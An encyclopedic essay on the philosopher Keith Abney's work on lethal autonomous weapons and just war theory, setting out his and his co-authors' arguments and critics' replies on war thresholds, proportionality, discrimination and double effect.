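# Keith Abney on autonomous weapons and the future of just war theory

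## Abney's writings on military robots and the just war terms they use

Keith Abney is a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly) in San Luis Obispo who has written since 2008 on whether robots may fight wars. This is a question in just war theory, which concerns when a state may begin a war, how soldiers may fight it and how it should end. For most of the theory's history, just war theorists assumed that the fighters would be human. Abney's work examines what happens to the theory's rules when the fighter is a lethal autonomous robot, a machine that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Many writers call such a machine an autonomous weapon.

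Abney is a senior lecturer in philosophy and a senior fellow of Cal Poly's Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group, a think tank that began in 2007 and studies the risks and ethics of new technologies, especially in security and defense. The contributor's note in Yvonne Masakowski's collection *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2020) lists robotics, AI, space ethics, bioethics and military technology among Abney's fields.

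### Four texts, 2008 to 2020

The group first worked on nanotechnology. Interest in military robots grew during the Iraq War, and the group's director, the philosopher Patrick Lin, then began working with Abney and a former engineering professor from the University of Southern California, according to Mustang News' *Cal Poly professors lay the groundwork for emerging technology and sciences*. In December 2008, Lin, Abney and the engineer, George Bekey, delivered a report of about a hundred pages, *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney 2008), to the US Navy's Office of Naval Research, which had funded the work.

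The Navy had practical reasons to be interested. By 2007, according to news reports cited in the paper, the United States had sent more than 5,000 robots to Iraq and Afghanistan, where they had neutralized 10,000 roadside bombs. Congress wanted a third of deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. Most of the robots in use then were semi-autonomous at best.

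Lin and colleagues say early on that they aim "not to encumber research on autonomous military robotics" but to help guide it responsibly. Part of their reasoning is tactical, since a backlash can stall the whole field if developers ignore risks until the public reacts, as they think happened with genetically modified food. They were surprised that the Pentagon's plan for unmanned systems up to 2032 never used the word "ethics" and touched on risk only in one sentence about privacy.

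The sponsor and aim of the 2008 report are relevant to how it presents its case. Abney and his two co-authors begin with what they call a presumptive case for military robots (fewer dead soldiers, no fatigue, no vengeful rage) and only then turn to the worries, including malfunction, hacking, unclear responsibility and a lower threshold for going to war. This doesn't make their arguments wrong, but it puts the burden of proof on objectors from the first page. All three signed the report, so its claims can't be attributed to Abney alone. They also credit Peter Asaro, whose objection to military robots they answer elsewhere in the text, with contributing to the discussion of legal responsibility.

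A year later, Lin, Bekey and Abney published *Robots in War* (2009), a 19-page survey for an academic collection. It has the same authors, funder and award numbers as the 2008 work, and its opening is almost word for word the same, except that the promise not to "encumber" research is now a promise not to "limit" it. They write from an American perspective but offer the discussion to any nation developing such machines. Their examples of what had already gone wrong include a semi-autonomous cannon of the South African army that malfunctioned in October 2007, killing nine friendly soldiers and wounding 14. Because the 2008 and 2009 works share so much text, agreement between them counts as only one statement of a position.

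Abney alone wrote the next text, *Autonomous Robots and the Future of Just War Theory* (Abney, 2013). It is chapter 25 of the *Routledge Handbook of Ethics and War*, edited by Fritz Allhoff, Nicholas Evans and Adam Henschke. It begins on page 338, between Christian Enemark's chapter on drones and Heather Roff's on responsibility and lethal autonomous robots. The editors wanted contributors to test four assumptions of modern just war theory: the rules for starting wars, the rules for fighting them, the state as the party at war, and the soldier as the one who fights. A robot that fights challenges the last assumption most directly.

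The publisher's page gives the chapter's title and length, 14 pages, but no abstract or text, and no open copy appears to be available. Readers without access must rely on passages that other scholars quote and on inference from the 2008 report, one sentence of which recurs almost word for word in the chapter. That sentence is good evidence that Abney reused some of the report, but not that the chapter repeats all of it. In a 2015 review of the *Routledge Handbook of Ethics and War*, the philosopher Jonathan Parry listed four of its chapters as revised versions of earlier publications, and Abney's was not among them. Attributing to the chapter a claim found only in the 2008 report, by Lin, Bekey and Abney, is therefore a guess, though often a reasonable one.

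"Space War and AI", chapter 4 of Masakowski's collection, is the most recent of the four texts. In it, Abney considers how robotic fighters and the environment of space will force people to rethink the ethics of war.

### What counts as a robot

Lin and colleagues define a robot as a powered machine that senses, thinks and acts. Under this definition, a child's toy car on a wired remote control is not a robot, because every movement it makes depends on the child. The Predator, a drone that US Air Force crews fly from a distance, is a robot only to the extent that it makes some decisions itself, such as how to navigate. A robot doesn't have to carry weapons or be able to travel, so an industrial arm or a fixed sentry gun with a swiveling turret can be one.

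They define autonomy as a machine's capacity to operate in the real world without external control once someone has activated it, for extended periods and "at least in some areas of operation". Under that last qualification, a machine can be autonomous in some functions and not in others. A Predator that steers itself is autonomous in navigation, but it is not a lethal autonomous robot, because a human operator must have the target in view before the lethal weapon can be used.

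Abney and his co-authors require that a robot think "in a deliberative, non-mechanical sense", which seems a lot to ask of a navigation system. Yet they also set aside the question of whether machines can think at all. They hint at a way to resolve this tension by reading "thinks" through their definition of autonomy: a machine thinks, for their purposes, if it settles some matters without a human settling them for it. On this minimal reading, the Predator meets the requirement and the toy car does not, as they intend.

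When philosophers call a person autonomous, they often mean that the person can govern their own conduct and answer for it. Lin and colleagues explicitly exclude that sense from their definition, along with free will, personhood and political rights. A robot can be fully autonomous in their sense and bear no more moral responsibility than a landmine. They allow that some robots may turn out to be moral agents, able to make moral judgments and act on them, but this would need a separate argument because it doesn't follow from the definition of autonomy.

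### Just war theory and its conditions

Lin and colleagues begin their explanation of why war has rules with coercion, which they define as using or threatening force to persuade. Within a country, the police and the courts may legitimately use coercion to restrain those who coerce others illegitimately. No institution has comparable power over states, so states meet illegitimate coercion with coercion of their own, and the result is war. Just war theory is the attempt to distinguish legitimate uses of such coercion from illegitimate ones. Its roots go back to Aristotle and Augustine. Aquinas began its systematic treatment, and states drew on it when they developed the modern laws of war in the twentieth century.

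Just war theory has three parts. *Jus ad bellum* sets the conditions under which resorting to war is just. *Jus in bello* sets the rules for fighting justly once a war has begun. *Jus post bellum*, a newer concern, covers conduct after the official end of a war, including occupation, surrender and the release of prisoners.

The authors use these headings for both the law and the morality of war, and they move freely between the two. This is convenient for their proposal that a military robot should obey the law and its orders on when to fire, as a stand-in for a full morality, which nobody yet knows how to program. But showing that a robot obeys the law doesn't establish that it acts rightly.

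They report a rough consensus among theorists on six conditions for *jus ad bellum*. A war that fails any one of them is unjust.

1. Proper authority: a competent authority, normally a recognized state, must wage the war for a publicly stated purpose. This rules out secret wars. It also makes it hard to justify any revolution, as the authors point out.
2. Just cause: the war must answer a sufficient wrong, as in self-defense, the defense of innocent people against unjust attack, or the restoration of rights. Other states may intervene where a government has lost its moral right to rule (the examples are Kosovo and Darfur). Preemptive war against a threat that is only looming fails on the usual interpretation.
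3. Proportionality: the good that the war achieves must be in proportion to the evil of waging it. The authors' example of a failure is the "Soccer War" of 1969 between Honduras and El Salvador, a massive war over a small wrong.
4. Last resort: the state must have exhausted peaceful means, such as negotiation. But how can a state be sure that talks have failed until the other side attacks?
5. Reasonable success: a state may not fight a war that it cannot possibly win, since the deaths would serve no purpose. It must resist in some other way.
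6. Right intention: the state must have the right motive as well as the right grounds. An attack that is just when the aim is self-defense becomes unjust when the aim is revenge or control of oil, even if every shot is the same.

*Jus in bello*, as far as it concerns the treatment of the enemy, consists of two rules. One is again called proportionality, but it applies to a single attack rather than the whole war. An attack may use no more force, and do no more harm, than its military aim warrants. For example, an army may shell a hillside to drive the enemy off it, but may not use a nuclear weapon that destroys the hill and all life within 100 square kilometers.

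The other rule is discrimination, which permits attacks on combatants and forbids intentional attacks on noncombatants. Lin and colleagues derive it from their account of coercion. Enemy soldiers resist by force, so an army may use force to make them stop. Civilians don't resist this way, and victory does not require coercing them. The rule forbids only intentional attacks because a ban on all harm to civilians would lead to pacifism. No war that anyone has fought or could realistically imagine would satisfy such a ban.

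Theorists usually judge the two sets of rules separately. The authors illustrate this with My Lai, the Vietnamese village where American soldiers massacred civilians in 1968. A soldier who took part was guilty of war crimes for killing the villagers, whether or not the war itself was just. The reason for the separation is that political leaders decide whether to go to war and soldiers decide how to act in it, and it seems unfair to blame people for decisions they can't control.

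This separation has opponents on two sides. Defenders of "total war" hold that a just cause permits any means, because the enemy gave up all claim to consideration by starting the war unjustly. The authors trace this attitude to General Sherman's march through Georgia and the bombing of cities in the Second World War. They answer that customary law, the Geneva and Hague Conventions and the codes of professional armies have long limited war. This reply mostly shows that states have accepted limits, so it is not decisive against someone who thinks states follow such rules only when it suits them. It is stronger against the claim that limits in war make no sense at all.

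The other challenge comes from philosophers such as Jeff McMahan, who wrote the opening chapter of the handbook that includes Abney's. In Parry's summary, McMahan argues that soldiers can be responsible for finding out whether their war is just. If he is right, a soldier who follows the rules of combat in an unjust war may still be doing wrong. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that not everyone accepts the separation of *jus ad bellum* from *jus in bello*, but they build on it. They reason that no robot will be deciding to start a war any time soon, so the rules that bear directly on robots are those of *jus in bello*. Any effect on *jus ad bellum* would have to come through the political leaders who own the machines.

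Working from a list of conditions in this way is open to a complaint Parry made about several essays in the handbook, that they take "a rather 'checklist' approach to applied ethics". Parry wrote that these essays apply general principles to particular cases from the top down, while the most interesting recent work asks what the principles should be. Parry did not say which essays, and the review mentions Abney only once, as one of three contributors on the morality of unmanned or autonomous weapons. Not every reviewer shared this complaint. Erwin (2017) warmly praised the same *Routledge Handbook of Ethics and War* and saw the just war tradition as a body of precepts that adapts to new circumstances while keeping its central ideas.

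The complaint would have some force against the 2008 report. The report notes problems with the principles, for instance over revolutions and preemptive war, but does not resolve them before discussing whether robots can comply. That method is sensible if the principles are sound and only the machines are new, but it works less well if the principles depend on a fact about war that robots would change, such as the risk to a country's own people when it sends an army to fight.

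## Whether robots make it too easy to go to war

The risk to a country's own soldiers is one of the things that makes governments hesitate before a war. Robots would reduce it, and some critics think this is a reason not to build them. Lin and colleagues attribute the objection to Asaro, to the philosopher Robert Sparrow and to the roboticist Noel Sharkey. In steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A side that sends robots in place of soldiers loses fewer of its own people.
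2. Fear of such losses, and of their political cost, restrains leaders from starting wars.
3. So leaders who have robots will start more wars.
4. So it is wrong to develop and deploy military robots.

The last step needs another premise. Robots would also save soldiers in wars that would have happened anyway, so the critics must hold that the harm of the extra wars outweighs this benefit.

Sharkey (2012), in *Killing Made Easy*, describes robots as the latest in a long line of weapons, from the bow to the cruise missile, that let people kill from farther away. Distance reduces both the fear of dying and the reluctance to kill. As evidence of this reluctance, Sharkey cites Brigadier General Marshall, an army historian who interviewed American soldiers during the Second World War and concluded that only 15 to 20 percent of riflemen were able or willing to fire. Sharkey acknowledges that critics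 have attacked Marshall's methods. Even if his findings hold, they concern soldiers, so they make it plausible that a robot army would shoot more readily than a human one, but not that a president would send it to war more readily.

Sharkey's material on drones is more relevant. The CIA first fired a missile from an armed Predator in Yemen in 2002, and later flew armed drones over Somalia and Pakistan. When a United Nations investigator asked for the legal justification in 2009, the United States declined to give one because the operations were covert. It is hard to imagine a government sending infantry into Yemen without giving a legal justification. The drones removed the risk to the attacker's own soldiers, as lethal autonomous robots would, though they were not autonomous themselves.

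Di Nucci, however, uses the Obama administration's policies in *Drones and the Threshold for Waging War* to argue that, if drones make war easier, the reason has more to do with domestic politics and international relations than with saving soldiers' lives. If he is right, the critics are wrong about the cause but could still be right that such machines lead to more war.

### The replies in the 2008 report

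Lin and colleagues begin by denying that robots affect whether a war is just. They argue that whether a war is in self-defense or a last resort doesn't depend on who fights it. They say the same of proportionality and call all these requirements non-consequentialist, meaning that the requirements don't depend on an action's results. That can't be right for proportionality, which compares the good a war achieves with the evil of waging it. If robots reduce the expected deaths, a war that would have been disproportionate with human soldiers may become proportionate. Robots can also affect whether a war meets the condition of reasonable success, since a state with a robot army may be able to win wars it would otherwise lose.

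For the other conditions, the reply is true but doesn't address the critics' concern, which is how many unjust wars leaders will start. Suppose a government has ten disputes with its neighbors in a decade and only two of them would justify war. If it fights three times with human soldiers, at least one of those wars is unjust. If it fights six times because robots make war easier, at least four are unjust, even though the same two disputes would justify war. The reply does succeed against a cruder version of the objection, that merely developing robots seems to "fail a jus ad bellum test". Developing a weapon is not starting a war, so the critics have to argue from the likely effects of an arms policy.

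Another reply is that the objection would also rule out better armor, longer-range missiles and battlefield medicine, since these reduce a side's losses too. If it is wrong to use anything that makes war easier to enter, armies should go back to bayonets, which the authors think is ridiculous. They add that other nations would probably not follow, so a country that gave up such technology would put itself at a disadvantage.

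This argument refutes the view that a technology is wrong whenever it reduces a side's losses in war. It is weaker against the view that each technology should be judged separately. Field medicine saves many lives and probably tempts few leaders to go to war. A robot army might remove a side's military deaths almost entirely, and a leader who expects no deaths is in a different position from one who expects somewhat fewer.

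Abney and his co-authors partly accept this. Later in the report they grant that there is "something sensible" about wanting war to have terrible consequences, which they call the basis for just war theory. They add that the increasing horrors of war have reinforced the need for moral limits. They intend this as grounds for optimism, but it better supports the critics. If horror helped produce the limits, making war less horrible for the stronger side may weaken the pressure to keep them.

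Their remaining reply is that a state could deter war by building a force so overwhelming that nobody would risk fighting it. They concede that this may be unrealistic and "may merely spark an arms race", but they think deterrence has worked reasonably well so far with nuclear weapons. Yet nuclear deterrence works by making war terrible for both sides, which is the restraint the critics want to preserve. A robot army would deter other states from attacking its owner without deterring the owner from going to war.

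Other parts of the 2008 report give reasons to doubt that the deterrence would last. The authors expect weaker enemies to turn to more desperate methods, perhaps including nuclear or biochemical weapons, and rivals to copy the machines, possibly after capturing one intact. They also suggest that any lowering of the barriers to war would be temporary. They may be right, but a leader can start several wars while the advantage lasts.

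Some scholars quote a sentence from page 340 of Abney's 2013 chapter, according to which robots "will make war less terrible and therefore more tempting", as if Abney were making the objection himself. The sentence appears almost word for word in the 2008 report, where Lin and colleagues are stating their opponents' case and immediately add that the argument has "multiple flaws". Abney probably also used it to state the opposing case, since so little of the wording changed. But this is unconfirmed, and Abney may have come to accept the objection by 2013.

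### Roff on wars of self-defense

The objection so far concerns leaders who are willing to break the rules. Roff (2015) makes a bolder argument in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Jus ad Bellum Proportionality*, that a state whose leaders want to follow the rules still fails the proportionality condition if it plans to fight with autonomous weapons, even when it is defending itself against an unjust aggressor.

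Roff uses the philosopher Thomas Hurka's account of proportionality. In this account, a state may count only the benefits of war that belong to its just cause, such as keeping its territory, and not others, such as a boost to its economy. It must weigh those benefits against every harm it can foresee, including harm to other countries.

In Roff's example, State A threatens State D without justification, and D considers sending only robots. If D looks no further than the first round of fighting, the choice seems easy, because its own people are safe and the harm falls on the aggressor. But the robots may fail, and D may then have to send soldiers against an enemy that the robots have embittered. D must therefore add up the benefits and harms of every round:

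P = Σ (b(Tᵢ) − h(Tᵢ))

Here b(Tᵢ) stands for the relevant benefits in round i and h(Tᵢ) for the harms. The values in later rounds depend on what happened in earlier ones. The war is proportionate only if P is at least zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first round has benefits of 10 and harms of 4, for a total of 6. If the enemy's anger prolongs the war, and a second round brings benefits of 2 and harms of 11, the total falls to −3.

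Roff gives two reasons to expect a negative total. The first is that robots make peace harder to reach. American drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia caused resentment and helped terrorist groups recruit. Roff thinks autonomous weapons would have a stronger effect, because a state that uses them shows that it considers the enemy's people not worth the risk of a human soldier. The second is that if one state used these weapons, it would set off an arms race. Roff concludes that a state must be willing to risk its own people. Roff admits that this looks perverse when machines could take their place, but replies that the apparent saving of lives comes from counting only one round.

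Roff calls these arguments "conjectural", and the formula can't settle the matter without values for its terms. Some of the evidence also fits the example poorly. The United States used its drones against terrorist groups, not an invading army. To show that hatred prevents settlements, Roff relies partly on research into civil wars, about two-thirds of which end in surrender or destruction. But State A and State D are fighting an interstate war, and 67 of the 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991 ended in negotiated settlements. Wars fought by people also have later rounds and leave hatred behind. To object to robots in particular, Roff would need to show that a war fought with them is worse overall than the same war fought by soldiers, counting the soldiers' deaths.

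Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, replies to both of Roff's reasons. Any imbalance in numbers, position or technology can cause resentment, and most modern wars already set powerful states against much weaker armed groups, so robots might add little resentment. Phillips adds that justice does not require a state to appease an enemy who is in the wrong. On the arms race, Phillips argues that more robots need not mean more wars, since states must still treat war as a last resort. The states able to build these weapons are large, stable democracies, where Phillips expects heavy oversight to prevent rash use.

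The point about resentment is fair, at least for wars against insurgents. The rest is less convincing. A last-resort rule helps only if leaders follow it, and the critics' main worry is that they won't. A large, stable democracy carried out the covert drone strikes that Sharkey describes. States that aren't democracies want such weapons too. Roff opens with a remark by Dmitry Rogozin, Russia's deputy prime minister in 2014, who wanted war robots "so that our boys do not die".

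Phillips nonetheless finds a different problem under *jus ad bellum*, in the condition of proper authority. If a state deploys autonomous weapons in peacetime to watch for armed groups, and the weapons open fire on their own, then a machine has begun the hostilities, and it is unclear whether any government decided to start them. Lin, Bekey and Abney had set this possibility aside in 2008 as too unlikely, so Phillips's case would need a separate answer.

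### Wood on Rwanda and Ukraine

Wood (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War*, challenges the objection at almost every step, drawing on work by the philosopher Maciej Zając. Wood accepts that fear of casualties is a strong deterrent, at least in states that respect rights, but argues that other consequences are already enough to prevent most wars. The United States could bomb the Bahamas, Barbados or Grenada into surrender with hardly any losses, but the political, economic and moral consequences deter it. Grenada is a poor example, since the United States invaded it in 1983, but it's still true that many wars never happen even though the attacker would suffer almost no losses.

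Wood argues that governments that care less about such costs don't care about their soldiers either. Writing in late 2022, Wood says Russia would already have left Ukraine if it cared about casualties. But Russia's willingness to continue after heavy losses doesn't show that its leaders would have started the war if they had expected those losses. Wood also reports that they invaded partly because they expected the Ukrainian government to fall quickly.

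Wood then argues that some additional wars would be good. In Rwanda in 1994, killers murdered between 500,000 and 800,000 civilians in about 100 days, mostly with rudimentary weapons. Almost any outside force could have saved many of them. Neither the United States nor the United Nations acted, which Wood attributes to the deaths of nineteen American servicemen in Somalia the year before. If robots could have gone instead, this obstacle would have disappeared.

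Rwanda is a strong example, but it is hard to reconcile with what Wood said earlier. If nineteen deaths were enough to keep the United States out, then fear of casualties can by itself keep a country from going to war, as the critics claim. Robots would presumably weaken that restraint for bad wars as well as good ones. Wood expects the additional wars to be almost exclusively humanitarian, because other considerations already deter aggression. That prediction depends on which governments will have robots and what they will want, and the case of Russia hardly supports it. Rwanda would also have been difficult for robots, because they would have had to tell killers from victims when many of the killers wore no uniform.

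Wood's other proposal is to supply autonomous weapons instead of sending an army. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, NATO countries gave Ukraine weapons and intelligence but sent no combat units, for fear of war with Russia. Wood suggests that autonomous weapons could do some of the work those units would have done. They could guard one stretch of the front against tanks and aircraft while Ukrainian soldiers concentrated elsewhere. Some could be modest adaptations of weapons Ukraine already had, such as the NLAW, a shoulder-fired anti-tank missile that soldiers can learn to use in less than a day. The operator currently has to lock on to a target before firing. With an autonomous version, the operator would only have to fire in roughly the right direction, and the missile would select a vehicle itself.

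Russia might respond by declaring that supplying autonomous weapons is the same as sending troops. Wood doubts that any state would want this rule, since simple autonomous munitions are likely to become ordinary items of trade, and no country wants every arms sale to draw it into a war. This argument is persuasive for missiles and defensive guns. It is less so for machines that can replace a soldier, and Wood accepts that states might reasonably treat highly advanced ones as combat units, which would make them riskier to send.

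Another worry is that autonomous weapons could start or widen a war by reacting too fast for anyone to stop them. In a RAND Corporation war game, a missile strike meant only as a show of force set off automatic return fire, although this did not escalate the conflict in the game. Wood replies that a state could place its weapons well inside its own border, perhaps twenty kilometers back, and announce that they will attack any military vehicle that reaches them and that no human can override them. An invader would then be like someone who walks into a marked minefield. But Lin and colleagues mention landmines as a weapon that is generally banned, partly because nobody is watching when they go off. Wood's weapons could at least choose their targets, and they would pose less danger to civilians if used against tanks and aircraft, but without an override nobody could correct a mistake at the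 last moment.

### Whether the theory itself needs revising

All these arguments use the traditional conditions for a just war, but in the 2013 chapter Abney doubts that those conditions can stay as they are. He writes that new capabilities change people's understanding of what war is, as well as how armies fight it, and therefore require "clarifications, if not wholesale revisions, to ethical concepts and theories" (p. 338, as quoted by other scholars).

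Some philosophers have used this passage against the lower-threshold objection. They argue that critics who say robots will make war more frequent are assuming that war will remain the same kind of thing, so that one can count wars before and after. New weapons have upset that assumption before. The idea of sparing civilians makes little sense for a bomb that destroys a city, and drones raised the question of whether killing without any risk to oneself is war at all. On this view, the critics should first explain what robots will make more common.

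That is a reasonable demand for clarity, but the critics can meet it. They can drop the word "war" and say that robots will lead governments to kill more people without good reason. Changing the concept of war does not answer that charge. It may even hide the problem, if a government can use robots abroad for years without anyone calling it a war.

The 2008 report is closer to clarifying just war theory than to revising it wholesale. Lin and colleagues see "serious issues" with traditional *jus ad bellum* and think it will continue to evolve. They hope that robots will lead to more sophisticated thinking about just war, and they suggest that the spread of robots may require new treaties and amendments to the laws of war. But they carry out almost none of this revision, and mostly ask whether a robot could follow existing rules.

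Their descriptions of the machines are also in tension. When they answer the critics, they compare robots to armor and longer-range missiles, which changed war without overturning its ethics. In their conclusion, they say that robots begin a new era in warfare, perhaps more so than airplanes or nuclear weapons did. If the conclusion is right, the comparison with armor is weak. Abney's sentence on page 338 fits the conclusion better than it fits their answer to the critics.

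The disputes over Roff and Phillips suggest where clarifying just war theory would be useful. Roff argues that when robots guard a border, the first threat is to machines, and nobody may kill merely to protect property. Phillips answers that the real threat is to the state's territory. Theorists traditionally did not have to separate these threats when defining an imminent attack, because an invading army normally endangered soldiers, civilians and territory together. The requirement of proper authority also needs clarifying if a machine can start hostilities, but neither problem seems to require a new theory.

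In "Space War and AI" (2020), Abney extends the idea that ethics must change with the means of war to war in space. Lin and colleagues had discussed space only briefly in 2008. They called a "star wars" scenario unlikely and worried more that military robots would lead to an expensive race for "the ultimate high ground", but they noted that fighting in orbit would create countless pieces of debris and threaten communications satellites. Debris makes the proportionality condition harder to apply. Two states could fight a war entirely with robots, kill nobody directly, and still leave wreckage that endangers the satellites of countries that had no part in it. These harms would count against the war as they would on Earth, but leaders would have to estimate them over a much longer period and could not rely on body counts to do so.

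## Whether robots can fight within the rules of war

The main case for military robots in the 2008 report is that they would fight more lawfully than people do. Lin and colleagues develop this case over several chapters, and it has four premises:

1. A robot doesn't have to behave perfectly. It only has to behave better than human soldiers do.
2. Soldiers commit many of their war crimes out of fear, anger or a wish for revenge, and a robot feels none of these.
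3. Programmers can give a robot the laws of war and the rules of engagement for its mission, which are a military's instructions on when its forces may fire.
4. After enough development and testing, robots will tell combatants from noncombatants at least as well as soldiers can.

The authors conclude that *jus in bello* "would permit or even demand" the use of such robots. Presumably it would permit a robot that only equals human soldiers and demand one that does better. The authors think deploying robots would be wrong until they at least equal human soldiers.

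### Human conduct as the standard

The first premise comes from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology who works on programming ethical limits into weapons. Following Arkin, Lin and colleagues set aside whether anyone could build a morally infallible machine. They call human conduct "a low standard to satisfy", given how often soldiers break the rules.

In their 2009 paper, Lin and colleagues support this with a survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's Office. Fewer than half of the soldiers and marines thought noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade. According to Wood's *The Problem with Killer Robots*, the survey also found that about 4 percent of soldiers and 7 percent of marines admitted harming noncombatants unnecessarily, and that those with high anger were twice as likely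 to behave unethically as those with low anger.

These figures support the second premise, but they don't show how often soldiers' attacks wrongly hit civilians, which is needed to compare soldiers with robots. Calm people with bad information also kill civilians, and removing anger wouldn't prevent that. Emotions can also save lives. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, describes the worry that a robot would follow its orders and fire on an enemy who looks about to surrender, when a human soldier might feel empathy and spare that enemy.

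The standard also shifts within the 2008 report. The introduction calls for a robot that does better than humans, the chapter on risk for one whose mistakes are on average "no worse", and the conclusion for one that acts "at least as ethically". If robots only match soldiers, using them makes the army's own troops safer but leaves civilians no better off.

The comparison also depends on which humans the robot has to match. Lin and colleagues usually mean the typical soldier, but the alternative to a robot may be a drone crew thousands of miles away, who are in no danger and have less reason to panic. Their argument for robots over drone crews is instead that a robot near the target would avoid the delay between pulling the trigger and the weapon firing, and the risk of the communication link failing.

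### Proportionality and the "military Turing test"

Lin and colleagues expect proportionality to be the easier of the two rules for machines to follow. A robot would calculate the least force needed to achieve its military aim, and they find it "easy to imagine" that, after testing, a robot would do this at least as well as a human. It would then pass what they call the "military Turing test" for moral deployment.

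The name refers to Alan Turing's proposal to test a machine's intelligence by whether a questioner can distinguish its answers from a person's. To pass the military version, a robot must do at least as well as human soldiers. It could pass by doing noticeably better, so it doesn't have to be indistinguishable from them. The authors use the phrase in passing and don't say there who would run the test or in what conditions. The conditions matter because a robot might equal soldiers in an empty desert and do much worse in a crowded market.

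Their optimism is reasonable for one part of proportionality, choosing the smallest sufficient force. Later in the report, they admit that the rules are vague about the other part, deciding how much harm to civilians a military aim can justify. May an army kill one high-ranking combatant if five civilians will die too? What if the attack will also cause $10 million of unnecessary damage? A robot may need exact numbers to follow the rule, and nobody has agreed on any.

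Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, lists what a commander has to consider: the advantage expected from destroying the target, other ways to attack it, the chance that it will be exposed again, and the enemy's likely response. Sparrow thought only a machine with human-level general intelligence could make such judgments. Progress in AI since then has weakened this reason for doubt, but even with a more capable machine, someone would still have to decide how many civilian deaths a given advantage is worth. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, similarly argues that even the large body of law derived from just war theory may not be detailed enough to serve as a program.

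This weakens the third premise. Lin and colleagues recommend programming the laws of war partly because these laws are already written down, which would let engineers avoid disputes about ethical theory. But the law on proportionality leaves much to the judgment of whoever applies it, so the engineers would still have to take a position on those disputes.

### Discrimination

The authors think discrimination is harder because a robot has to classify people before it can apply any rule to them. Insurgents pose as civilians. Soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight are no longer legitimate targets, but they may wear the same uniform as soldiers who are. In one of the report's examples, a robot enters a building that terrorists use, and a girl chasing a ball runs toward it. In another, taken from Sharkey, a child points an ice cream cone at a robot on patrol.

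Lin and colleagues reply that an anxious soldier might shoot the girl too, and that a robot might be less likely to because it wouldn't panic. Calmness helps with the decision to fire, but only if the robot has recognized that she is a child, and the critics question whether it can.

Sparrow shows that identifying a legitimate target can depend heavily on context. Detecting a weapon isn't enough, because in some places men carry rifles as a matter of honor and children climb on old tanks in playgrounds. A badly wounded soldier lying alone may look much like one lying in ambush. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty seconds to comply*, adds that robots will struggle to recognize surrender, because their sensors give them a poor picture of the world and signals of surrender vary with the situation.

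The 2008 report offers several ways to reduce the problem. An army could use robots only in a "kill box", an area of heavy fighting from which civilians have presumably fled. It could let them fire only at weapons, although a robot might still mistake an ice cream cone for a gun. It could also post them as sentries around areas that everyone knows are closed.

Sparrow, though a critic, accepts much of this approach. He rejects the claim that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate, because there are few civilians in submarine warfare, and tanks and combat aircraft look different from cars and airliners on radar. He thinks autonomous weapons might even outperform people in such settings, but doubts that they could lawfully fight insurgents or infantry in cities for the foreseeable future. The truth of the fourth premise may therefore depend on where the robots fight, and an argument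 for using them at sea doesn't automatically extend to towns.

Horowitz likewise distinguishes between munitions and platforms. A person still chooses to launch a munition, such as a missile, at a particular target or set of targets. A platform, such as a drone that patrols searching for insurgents, has to do far more of the discriminating itself. Even a simple munition can go wrong. Israel's Harpy, a missile that circles until it detects a certain type of radar, will attack the radar whether it is on a military base or the roof of a school.

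The report's main safeguard is to test robots first in places without people, then in harder and harder tests, and only at the end around civilians. Lin and colleagues intend this to solve what they call the first-generation problem, which is that nobody knows how dangerous a new machine is until early versions have hurt someone. They are less confident in the next chapter, because a battlefield is messier than a test site, a robot's program may have millions of lines of code, and users of ordinary software keep finding faults after its release.

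Other technical doubts in that chapter concern control. An enemy could capture a robot and reprogram it, or a rogue officer could override its rules. An emergency shutdown switch would give the enemy something to attack, and linking robots together would create more opportunities for error. An enemy also has a reason to look for mistakes that no tester thought of. Bellaby notes how easily people already fool facial recognition software.

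How well robots discriminate in practice is an empirical question that bears directly on the fourth premise. Horowitz wrote in 2016 that convincing evidence was hard to gather because most of these weapons did not yet exist. Lin and colleagues were also mostly predicting, as was Sparrow. A good test would compare wrongful attacks by robots and by soldiers on the same kind of mission. Results from systems that only recommend targets would be less useful, because a person who approves each strike may catch the machine's errors or add new ones.

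### Double effect and the duty to accept risk

Discrimination forbids only intentional attacks on noncombatants, so just war theorists need a way to judge attacks that will foreseeably kill some of them. Lin and colleagues use the doctrine of double effect, a principle from the natural law tradition. It permits an action with a foreseen bad effect if the action meets four conditions:

1. The act is not wrong in itself.
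2. The good effect comes directly from the act, and not from the bad effect.
3. The good effect is important enough to compensate for the bad one.
4. The person acting foresees the bad effect but does not intend it.

The report applies this to an attack on a military base where doctors, cooks and janitors work. Attacking enemy soldiers in war is not wrong in itself, so the first condition holds. The second holds if the army gains its advantage by destroying the base rather than by killing or frightening these workers. The third depends on how much the base matters and how many noncombatants will die. The fourth requires that the army not aim at the workers and that it would be glad if they all escaped.

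The authors add that an army must try to keep the harm low. It should therefore avoid the noncombatants' sleeping quarters and attack when the fewest of them are on the site, perhaps late at night. A night attack will spare most of the staff if they go home in the evening, but it may catch them asleep if they live on the base, which is why the condition about sleeping quarters matters.

A robot could help with some of this, for instance by counting people on the site and waiting for them to leave. But the fourth condition is about intention, and a robot of the kind Lin and colleagues describe has no aims of its own, so the intention must be that of the commander who sends it. Using a precise robot therefore doesn't make an attack permissible if the commander intends to kill the cooks.

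Michael Walzer, a leading modern just war theorist, thinks it isn't enough for soldiers not to intend harm to civilians. They must also intend and try to reduce the risk to civilians, even if this increases the risk to themselves. For example, they might have to move closer to a target to be sure of hitting it and not the house next door. Lin and colleagues point out that Walzer doesn't say how close they must go, or whether a bomber crew with accurate weapons may stay at a safe height.

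Arkin thinks robots can fulfill this duty more easily than soldiers, and the authors agree. A frightened person finds it hard to accept a greater risk of dying to protect strangers. A robot has no life to protect, so it can approach, wait for a better view and hold its fire even while someone is shooting at it. This is the strongest part of the case for robots because it requires only that losing a machine matters much less than losing a person, not that robots have better judgment than soldiers.

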